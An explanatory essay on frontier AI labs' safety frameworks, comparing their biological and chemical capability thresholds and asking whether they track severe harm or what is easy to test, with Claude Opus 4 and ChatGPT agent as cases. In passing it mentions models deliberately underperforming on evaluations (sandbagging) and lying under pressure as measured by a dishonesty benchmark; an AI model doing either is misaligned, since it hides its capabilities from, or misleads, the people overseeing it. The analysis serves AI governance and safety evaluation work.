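# Do capability thresholds in AI labs' safety policies track severe harm or what is easy to measure?

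## How a capability threshold works

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify and limit severe risks from its most capable AI models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed within months, and sixteen companies promised to write their own at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The idea for such policies came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

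The policies began as voluntary promises, and lawmakers have since borrowed from them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws that built on them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice are meant to define risk tiers by what a model can do, and the tiers must be measurable. On a plain reading, a company that follows the code cannot adopt a threshold that nobody knows how to test, however severe the harm it addresses.

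### From a feared outcome to a safeguard

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives a fairly full account of where thresholds come from. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Analysts may start from an outcome they fear, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market. They then write a threat scenario that sets out who would attempt it, with what skills and money, in what steps, and where a model could help. From the scenario they work out what a model would have to be able to do to make a real difference, and they write that ability down as the capability threshold. Analysts can also start from what models can already do and work out how someone might misuse it. The Forum thinks good threat modelling combines both approaches.

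The lab then runs proxy evaluations, which are tests whose results indicate whether a model may have reached a threshold. People weigh the results and decide. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

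If the lab concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, it adds safeguards that filter the model's answers, limit who gets access, and protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft. Anthropic calls the set of safeguards it first switched on in May 2025 ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. It ties them to CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, while CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Once safeguards are in place, the lab still has to judge whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model.

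OpenAI's Astra model went through most of this chain in 2026. The company first judged that Astra might reach "Critical", its highest level for cyberattacks. After gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, it announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that it now believed the model met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. "Believed" is the company's own word, and a fair one, because people reached this conclusion by judging a body of evidence.

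Companies publish this reasoning in a few forms. A system card comes out with a model and describes the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which assesses the risks from all its current models. A safety case, which is more demanding, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI still described safety cases as an aspiration and doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

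### The threshold is one thing and the test another

A company can base its thresholds on severity but its tests on measurability, meaning how cheaply, repeatably and clearly testers can examine a capability. For example, a threshold might describe exactly the kind of help that would let a small group kill thousands of people, while the test behind it is a set of multiple-choice questions. Readers could therefore reach different conclusions about what drove the company's choices depending on whether they read only the framework or only the test results.

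Anthropic's policy lists thresholds, but the company writes that it cannot yet give much advance detail on which evaluations will show that a model has passed one. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions or tasks. Leaving the evaluations open lets a company adopt better methods later, but it also leaves the company discretion when a result would be inconvenient. A fixed score gives outsiders something to check, but ties the threshold to whatever the benchmark happens to measure.

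In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, Pistillo (2025) describes capability levels as a proxy for risk. The test is in turn a proxy for the capability, so judging risk from a test score takes two inferences, and either can be wrong. Pistillo, who works at the safety organisation Apollo Research, also cites complaints from other researchers that companies define their thresholds so loosely that reasonable observers could disagree about whether a model had crossed one.

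### Four kinds of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes four things a company could set a threshold on, one of which is capability.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. Anyone with the training records can measure it, and models trained with more computation have so far tended to be more capable. But better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so the threshold can miss a small dangerous model and catch a large harmless one. The Forum recommends compute thresholds only as a first filter.

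A risk threshold limits the estimated risk itself, usually expressed as the probability of a given amount of harm, in deaths or money. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can draw on long records and well-understood failures. AI developers have neither, but some researchers argue that companies should set such limits anyway.

A capability threshold names something a model can do that would pose an unacceptable risk if the company added no safeguards.

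An outcome threshold names an intolerable result and the scenarios that lead to it. Assessors then try to establish whether the model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. Meta's framework uses thresholds of this kind.

Capability thresholds are the most widely adopted kind. The Frontier Model Forum's explanation is that they are a closer proxy for risk than compute is, and easier to measure than risk itself, which makes them an effective compromise. This partly supports the sceptics, because by the industry's own account measurability helped decide which kind of threshold companies would use. But it doesn't show that measurability also decided which capabilities they chose or how high they set the thresholds. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) repeats the reasoning a year later, and acknowledges that developers still find it hard to aim evaluations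 at the capabilities most correlated with risk.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), which offers a starting point for shared safety standards, is nearer the compute end. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, reports that OpenAI wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive capability threshold, and that it refers to perplexity as a way to measure progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers can track it throughout training, so it is about as measurable as anything in the field. But a perplexity figure does not identify any particular harm, and someone would still have to work out what a given figure means for weapons or cyberattacks.

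### Severity and likelihood

Severity is how much harm an event would do if it happened. Risk combines severity and likelihood. For example, one hazard might kill ten people every year, while a disaster that would kill 10,000 people might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year. Both kill ten people a year on average, but the disaster is a thousand times more severe.

Frontier safety frameworks mainly address potential disasters. The Frontier Model Forum's conditions for including a danger include severity and a credible path to harm, and it notes that a path can be credible even when the event is unlikely. There is no agreed figure for "severe". For comparison, the Forum cites the British government's National Risk Register, which counts an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage.

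Companies consider severity mostly at the start of the chain from outcome to safeguard, when they choose which outcomes to worry about. The capability threshold comes later and is mostly about likelihood, since a model that helps novices makes an attack of a given size more probable. A model that helps experts design something worse than anything that exists also changes severity. The link between a company's thresholds and its definition of severe harm can be loose. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the company only partial credit for this definition, on the grounds that OpenAI does not explicitly link its capability thresholds to it.

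### What a test can show

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the next best aid, usually the internet. The most direct way to measure it is a trial in which one group gets the model and a control group gets ordinary online resources. Suppose 10% of the control group and 25% of the group with the model finish the task. The uplift is 15 percentage points. It can also be reported as a 2.5-fold increase, which sounds much more alarming.

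The answer also depends on what the control group may use. OpenAI's biological threshold compares a model with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic has used a 2023 baseline. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon compare a model with what is available now. With a moving baseline, successive models could each add too little to cross the threshold but add a lot in total, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". A fixed baseline avoids this, but holds a company to the same standard even after its competitors have released equally capable models with weaker safeguards. Many frameworks also require "significant" or "meaningful" uplift without giving a number, so someone still has to decide how much uplift crosses the threshold.

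Trials with people are slow and expensive, so companies often start with cheaper assessments. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three approaches. A relative assessment compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model the company has already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment tests a specific skill that experts think is holding attackers back. In a threat simulation, people work through a large part of a harmless stand-in for the threat scenario, some with the model and some without. If a cheaper assessment settles the question, the company can skip the more expensive ones.

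Labs often settle whether a model has crossed a threshold by ruling out a dangerous capability, which means showing from poor test results that the model lacks it. If a project needs a skill that a novice lacks and the model plainly cannot supply, the model cannot enable the novice to complete it. A model that can supply the skill may still not be enough, because the project can fail for many other reasons. To rule out a capability, testers also have to check that the model did not simply refuse the questions or underperform on purpose (researchers call this sandbagging), and that better prompts or tools would not have raised its score enough to change the conclusion. Even then, the conclusion may stop being true after the model's release, because someone may build such tools.

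A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. It can then no longer rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score is still only weak evidence that a model has one. The company is therefore less sure whether its model has reached the threshold than it was when its models were failing the test. The usual remedy is a harder test, if someone can write one in time.

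### Why the bottleneck matters

The bottleneck is the step in a harmful project that most limits its chance of success. A hypothetical example shows why it matters which step a test measures. If a project has four steps that must all succeed, with chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.5, its overall chance of success is their product, 1.8%. The table shows how that overall chance changes when a model helps with different steps.

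| Help from the model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.8% |
| Stage 1 becomes certain | 1 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.0% |
| Chance at stage 3 doubles | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 3.6% |
| Stages 1, 2 and 4 become certain | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 5.0% |

The help at stage 3 raises the whole project's chance of success by 1.8 percentage points, while the help at stage 1 raises it by only 0.2. Testing each stage separately would make the stage 1 help look more important, because it raises that stage's success rate by ten points, compared with five at stage 3. A company that tested only stage 1 could report that its model had eliminated failure there, even though the danger had barely changed. If the model eliminated failure at every stage except the third, the project would still have only a 5% chance of success.

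Rare successes also require larger trials to measure. By the usual sample-size formula (5% significance, 80% power), a trial needs roughly 435 people in each group to detect a rise from 5% to 10%, but only about 75 to detect a rise from 90% to 100%. In this example, then, the stage that matters most is also the hardest to test, even for a company that takes no shortcuts.

The numbers are based on the simplifying assumption that passing one stage has no bearing on the chance of passing the next. In real projects, people who manage a hard step are probably better than average at the others. Repeated attempts also matter. If a group could try stage 3 ten times, with the same small chance each time, it would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once, and stage 3 would hardly be a tighter bottleneck than stage 4.

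Analysts also don't always know where the bottleneck is. It may be tacit knowledge, which is skill that is hard to put into words and usually learned by practice. Written questions are a poor test of it. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that experts can pick the wrong bottleneck, in which case a model that fails the test might still help an attacker in ways nobody examined. A threat simulation depends less on identifying the bottleneck in advance, because participants run into many of the obstacles themselves. But the Forum doubts that companies could run a simulation for every model. The organisers also give participants a clear goal, a workplace and materials, which a real attacker would have to find alone.

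## What the published thresholds say

Companies revise their frameworks so often that any comparison needs dates. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The ninth, version 3.4, took effect on July 8. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on April 17, and xAI's new framework (2026) took effect on June 30. Meta first published a framework in February 2025.

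In version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. Constantin (2026) reported on August 18, 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting it after the Hugging Face breach. Two weeks later, when OpenAI announced its decision about Astra, it was still applying the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, 2026, which explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU. When OpenAI (2026) announced that document, it described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation for managing its most serious risks.

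### Biology and chemistry side by side

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have two thresholds that cover biological and chemical weapons. Google's also cover radiological and nuclear ones.

| Threshold | Who gets help | To do what | How much help counts | Compared with what | How severe the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon, and deploy it | The model can "significantly help" | No baseline given | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
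| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Design and deploy a novel weapon, from start to finish | The model can stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | "Meaningful" help that enables them to do it | The tools of 2021 | No scale given in the threshold |
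| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or (the model alone) produce a regulated or novel one | The expert can do it with the model, or the model needs no human | No baseline given in the threshold | Could cause millions of deaths |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Carry out one of Google's "reference scenarios" | Enough to add expected harm | A world without generative AI | Severe |
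| Google DeepMind, tracked level | The same actors | The same scenarios | Enough to create a "material risk" | A world without generative AI | Significant but not severe |

Anthropic and OpenAI set similar thresholds. The lower one covers beginners making weapons that already exist, and the higher one mainly covers skilled people making something new. Google DeepMind's two levels cover the same people but differ in severity. It added the lower level in April 2026 and has no separate level for experts or well-funded groups. Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team has millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes. Google's term "medium resourced" may or may not include such a team. If it doesn't, a model that helped only that kind of team would cross one of Anthropic's thresholds but neither of Google's.

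CB-2 is unusual because it is defined by a bottleneck. Anthropic describes scarce human expertise as the main barrier to novel weapons today, and a model reaches the threshold when it can replace that expertise. Anthropic (2026) reworded the threshold in May "to better track the threat model of concern". The definition appears to track severity, since Anthropic picked a terrible outcome and then the step it believes is hardest. But this depends on that belief being correct. If the main barrier is something other than expertise, a model could reach the threshold without adding much danger, or remove the real barrier without reaching the threshold.

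OpenAI's Critical level describes a different ability from CB-2, although the two look alike in a table. A model could reach CB-2 by providing a leading specialist's knowledge to a team that has no such specialist. The same model might still be no use to a leading specialist, in which case it would not meet the expert half of OpenAI's definition.

The baselines also differ slightly. The tools of 2021 and a world without generative AI are nearly the same baseline, because ChatGPT was not released until late 2022. Anthropic's 2023 baseline applies only to CB-2 and is somewhat more lenient, since any help a 2023 model could give counts as already available. For CB-1, Anthropic gives no baseline for judging whether help is significant.

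These fixed baselines are used only to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. When Google decides whether its safeguards are strong enough for release, it may also consider what other companies' models can do. Google reasons that if a rival's model is equally capable and poorly guarded, its own release probably adds little risk. OpenAI allows itself a similar adjustment under stricter conditions. It must rigorously confirm that a rival has released such a model, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

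As of 2025, Meta used outcome thresholds, which are defined by the harm itself. But they are hard to reach because a model must uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, and it doesn't if an attacker could do just as well with another model already on the market.

### How bad the outcome has to be

The severity standards differ by orders of magnitude, but Anthropic and OpenAI roughly agree about the worst case. For novel weapons, Anthropic considers events comparable to or worse than COVID-19, which killed millions of people. OpenAI uses a similar scale for its Critical level.

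The policies are less clear about the lower thresholds. Anthropic gives no figure for the "catastrophic damages" in CB-1. Elsewhere in its policy, it uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning of the term, with threats to human existence and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. Few existing chemical weapons could cause harm on that scale, so Anthropic probably means something less drastic in CB-1, but it doesn't specify what.

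OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Its High threshold does not include that scale. The threshold covers any "known biological or chemical threats" that a novice could create with the model's help, and some known chemical threats would kill dozens of people rather than thousands. Read literally, the threshold is more cautious than OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires. This is an example of the loose link between thresholds and severe harm that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* marked OpenAI down for.

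The *Frontier Governance Framework* makes the link look even looser. It includes risks of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or loss, from a single incident, which closely follows California's legal definition. "Thousands" of casualties is at least 40 times as many, and "hundreds of billions" of dollars is at least 200 times as much. Although OpenAI lowered the severity bar this far, the top two tiers for biological and chemical weapons repeat the wording of High and Critical, so those thresholds did not change.

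OpenAI seems to have started with a type of event, a terrorist attack with a known weapon, and the casualty figures seem to have come separately. If it had worked out the original thresholds from a figure for severe harm, we would expect a figure 40 times lower to produce different thresholds, or at least a sentence on why it didn't. A less likely explanation is that OpenAI saw no reason to write a second set of biological thresholds for regulators, because a weapon that could kill thousands could also kill more than 50.

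Google DeepMind's higher level is the only threshold in the table that refers to expected harm. Suppose a model added a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people, or ten deaths a year on average. Whether it crosses the threshold depends on the meaning of "additional expected harm at severe scale". If only the attack has to be severe, the model crosses it. If the added expected harm has to be severe, ten deaths a year is probably not enough. Google's general description of its critical levels, as points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, supports the first reading. The second would exclude most rare disasters, which these frameworks exist mainly to prevent.

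The companies also differ in how much more they promise to do at the higher threshold. At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. At CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. It recommends more for the whole industry, including safeguards that even well-resourced groups could not reliably defeat. Since version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic has kept those recommendations separate from its own commitments, saying it cannot promise to follow them while competitors do not.

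### An outcome in the world or a score on a test

In the table, Anthropic and OpenAI define their thresholds by what a model would let people do or could do by itself, and Google adds the harm that would result. None of the thresholds is a test score, so a model that answered every virology question correctly would not cross any of them for that reason alone. The strongest sceptical claim, that the threshold is simply the test, is therefore wrong about these three companies, at least as their policies are worded.

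xAI came much closer to fitting it. In February 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) left its thresholds blank but gave an example of what one might look like. The example was a score of 15% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory skills on which expert virologists averaged 22.1%. If xAI had adopted it, a benchmark score about two-thirds as high as the average expert's would have been the whole definition of dangerous capability.

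In its framework of December 30, xAI (2025) changed what its numerical thresholds measured and set two acceptance criteria that a model had to meet before release. The first required the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. xAI developed the queries with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and kept them internal.

This test measures refusals and is little evidence of capability. A model with expert knowledge could pass by declining to share it, and a weak model could fail by giving useless answers. The rate also counts every answered query equally, whether the answer is trivial or alarming. xAI planned to run the Virology Capabilities Test and three other capability benchmarks as well, but it set no pass mark for any of them. One can defend a refusal test as a check on safeguards, since a dangerous model that reliably refuses is less of a problem,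 but the test cannot show when a model has become dangerous enough to need those safeguards.

The second criterion concerned loss of control. xAI required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a public benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. xAI said that loss-of-control scenarios are speculative and hard to specify precisely, which is probably why it used an existing honesty test. But it did not connect the 50% limit to any amount of harm. Of all the criteria in these documents, this one best fits the explanation that labs set thresholds on what is easy to measure.

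The June 2026 framework drops both figures. xAI now commits to estimating the probability and severity of harm and making an overall judgement from all the available evidence. The framework's section on accepting risk refers to "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" but does not list any. An identical sentence appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published a month earlier, which then lists the tiers.

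METR's observation that xAI relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks therefore no longer describes xAI's acceptance criteria. The change doesn't seem to be an improvement, because nobody outside xAI can now tell what result would stop a release. The old numerical thresholds were poor measures of danger, but a model could fail them, and outsiders could run MASK themselves.

### Warning scores without numbers

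OpenAI and Google DeepMind do use scores, but as early warnings rather than as the thresholds themselves. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are levels of performance that would indicate a model may have reached a capability threshold. Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds" to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Neither company's framework gives figures for its indicative or alert thresholds.

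If a model scores below the indicative thresholds, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it has not reached High or Critical capability and recommend no further action. If the model scores above them, the group can ask for deeper work, such as expert testing or laboratory studies, before deciding. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that some of its tests can only rule a capability out.

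The written threshold therefore matters mostly for models that do well on the tests, because OpenAI can rule out the rest with an unpublished cutoff score. This is efficient if the cutoff is low enough, but if it is too high, a model could meet the description of High in the real world and the advisory group might never examine it closely.

The threshold for chemical weapons is particularly prone to this problem. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological weapons could do more harm, so severity clearly influenced what it chose to measure. But it also uses the results as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. A model with unusual strength in chemistry and ordinary skill in biology could therefore cross the High threshold as written without the scores showing it.

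Google's alert thresholds need not be test scores, since the company may also draw on expert assessments and other sources. Google may also update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable. This is sensible if the original threshold was too low, and a saturated test would otherwise trigger an alert for every new model. But a company could also do this to avoid the consequences of an alert, and outsiders cannot tell which has happened without published figures.

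### What the wording leaves to judgement

Most of the thresholds depend on a word like "significantly", "meaningful" or "material". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the AI Lab Watch blog, points out that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. If 1,000 novices tried, an average of 0.1 would succeed in the first case and all 1,000 in the second. Both figures fit the wording, even though the number who succeed largely determines whether the risk is small or disastrous.

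Anthropic's early policy was more exact. It relied on evaluations specified in advance and called for a sixfold scaling buffer between the models it tested and the threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped both and committed instead to making an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold. It explained that predefined tests could miss new risks or be more conservative than the real level of concern warranted, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Anthropic also admitted that it had already replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others it thought were better. In one domain, it had not explicitly designed its evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer.

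These are good reasons, and they give the threshold priority over the test, which counts against the view that labs choose thresholds because they are easy to measure. But following them also leaves outsiders with less to check. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would ultimately like third parties to decide whether such arguments are adequate. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, calls Google's April update an improvement overall but similarly objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

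Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI do not publish a rule for deciding from test results whether a model has reached a threshold. Suppose two companies ran the same trial and found that 2% of novices succeeded at a task without a model and 4% with one. Without breaking its published policy, one company could call the doubling significant and switch on its safeguards, while the other could call two percentage points insignificant and carry on.

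How a company handles doubt may therefore matter more than how it words the threshold. OpenAI writes in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A company that does this consistently will activate its safeguards once its tests can no longer rule out the capability, which could be well before a model can help a novice make a weapon.

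## The case that thresholds follow severity

Defenders of the current thresholds argue that companies chose them by thinking about catastrophes, and that even if the tests are crude, they are good enough to show that a weak model is safe. In 2025, when biology tests could no longer show that their models were safe, Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards without waiting for proof that the models were dangerous.

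### Working back from a catastrophe

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for concentrating on biological weapons. One is severity, since a virus could spread far beyond its first target while other weapons have more local effects. The other is that cheaper and more standardised biotechnology has weakened some practical barriers to an attack. Anthropic describes the danger as improbable but very harmful, and says its staff disagree about how large it is.

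Severity also influenced what Anthropic tested. Its threshold in 2025 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the company said it ran no chemical tests of its own that May because it was prioritizing biology. It relied on the British and American government AI institutes for chemical risks, and on a US nuclear security agency for radiological and nuclear ones.

Other companies have similar thresholds. The *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety thresholds from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It finds slight variations on one core threshold: whether a model gives people with little scientific training significantly more help in getting, making or using a biological weapon than they could find elsewhere. The companies fully agree only about these low-skilled actors. Several also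 have thresholds for helping experts, but the wording of those differs more.

The focus on novices is based on concern about harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version in force that May, explains that a model that helps novices could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this kind of damage. Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate.

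The Forum thinks crossing the threshold should mainly prompt further assessment or stronger safeguards, because someone with the information may still lack a laboratory or dangerous materials. On this reading, the threshold is a warning, and a fair number of false alarms would be acceptable.

Agreement among six companies is weaker evidence than it looks, because they talk to each other and read each other's policies. They might have reached the same threshold independently, or one might have written it and the others adapted it. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, noted that companies had published their thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them. He didn't mean this as a criticism, since thorough research first could have taken years. But outsiders mostly have to take the companies' word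 for the order in which they did things.

Karnofsky's own way of working back from a catastrophe was to look for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. He also allowed for society's response. For example, a model that is very good at fraud might do less harm than it first appears, because early cases would push banks to improve their detection.

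Damage was one of his five criteria. He also wanted a plausible threat, safeguards difficult enough to need advance planning, a capability that might emerge fairly soon, and a description precise enough to guide the design of a demanding test. So even when a method begins with severity, measurability affects which thresholds are kept. This seems reasonable to both critics and defenders who focus on measurement, since a threshold that nobody can test for gives a company no usable warning.

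### What a failed test can prove

A test can rule out a dangerous capability without resembling it, as long as it measures a prerequisite. For example, a low score on written questions can show that a model is unable to help with weapons work, even if the questions are little like that work, provided that any model able to help would do well on them. The company chooses which prerequisite to test by what it can measure, but it can still choose the dangerous capability by how severe the harm would be.

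A made-up example shows how well this can work and when it stops working. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance its new model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass the test 95% of the time, and a harmless one only 10% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 1.4%. Now suppose models have improved, and harmless ones pass 90% of the time. If the new model passes, the chance that it is dangerous rises only from 20% to 21%, so the company has learned almost nothing.

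The example assumes that the tested skill is a prerequisite. It may not be if an attacker could get the missing help from a colleague or another AI model and use the tested model for something else.

Karnofsky defended the use of easy tests in 2024, when models did badly enough on them to be far from the thresholds on most interpretations. But he warned that these tests would stop giving either reassurance or a clear sign of danger. He therefore proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could practically run. One would check whether a model could guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. He thought that if a model did well on this test, the company should arguably assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

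### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy already put the burden of proof on the company. The threshold in question was CBRN-3, the forerunner of CB-1, which also concerned significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. To keep a model on ordinary safeguards, known as ASL-2, Anthropic had to make a case in four parts:

- It had identified the most likely and consequential threats.
- Its tests gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills.
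- Testers with realistic resources could not get sufficiently useful results out of the model.
- It had made an informal forecast of how much the results might improve before the next round of testing.

If Anthropic couldn't make this case, it had to act as though the model had passed the threshold.

In May 2025 the company tested two new models, Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows the six kinds of biological test it used for this threshold.

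| Test | Anthropic's mark | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with people | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Questioning by biosecurity experts | No fixed mark | Substantially more risk in some parts of the process | Some improvement, but not enough to increase harm |
| Two long virology tasks, five attempts each | Below 50% rules the capability out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% | 55% and 63.5% |
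| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions about biological weapons | As good as experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Four sets of laboratory research questions | Human level on all four | Three of four | Approaching human level |

These results are mixed. Opus 4 passed the upper mark on one virology task but did slightly worse than its predecessor on the weapons questions, which Anthropic considered unreliable because people had to grade the answers. The Virology Capabilities Test didn't help, because the previous model had already beaten the experts on it.

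The planning trial was the closest to a direct measure of uplift. Participants, in groups of eight to ten, each had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. Every plan still contained critical failures.

Opus 4's result was inside the range that Anthropic had called acceptable, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule the capability out. This was sensible given the size of the trial. Anthropic reported a margin of 13 percentage points either way on both averages. If the true averages had been 22% and 65%, the uplift would have been almost threefold, which is outside the acceptable range.

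Several outside testers also reported that Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before, although the experts found errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2025) for the two models that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold. It released the model under ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action".

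This is probably the best single piece of evidence that thresholds follow severity. Anthropic could have cited the 2.8 line to justify releasing Opus 4 with ordinary safeguards. Instead, it accepted extra computing costs and the risk of blocking legitimate questions.

But according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model, even if it had not found them necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before they were needed and to start fixing their faults. The decision shows foresight, but it is weaker evidence of whether the threshold and its tests would have triggered the safeguards on their own.

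Anthropic's policy required it to use ASL-3 once it couldn't show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold, though the company also described the move as proactive and said the policy allowed it to err on the side of caution.

Sonnet 4 complicates the argument. Both of its scores on the long virology tasks were above 50%, so this test did not rule the capability out. Anthropic described the model as below the rule-in mark, which is a much easier standard to meet, and kept it on ASL-2. The company had other grounds, including the experts' report and the lower score in the planning trial, though it had run that trial with an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4. Weighing everything together may well have given the right answer, but it made "ruled out" a judgement about the evidence as a whole. A reader who applied the virology marks literally could not have ruled the capability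 out for either model.

Anthropic aimed the ASL-3 safeguards at the most severe harms. Separate AI models, called classifiers, checked users' requests and Opus 4's answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of dangerous information. At launch they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold was broader. Anthropic also monitored usage after the fact, rewarded people who reported weaknesses, and exempted vetted organisations. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, mainly against criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups. Anthropic kept the option of removing the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

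### OpenAI's first High designation

OpenAI announced its approach before it had a model to apply it to. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025), OpenAI said that it expected its coming models to reach the High threshold and that it would not wait for a biological incident before deciding how much protection was enough. It acknowledged that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon.

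A month later it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out long tasks on a computer. *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, an outside commentary, quotes OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak as saying it was the first model the company had classified as High for biological risk. The High threshold describes a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, according to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

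The test results did not require the decision. The agent did no better than earlier models on 350 virology questions. It had the highest score of any model so far on a set of questions about laboratory procedures, but the median expert did better. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the literature, and it answered four correctly. OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5 correct answers, but SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which exaggerates the difference.

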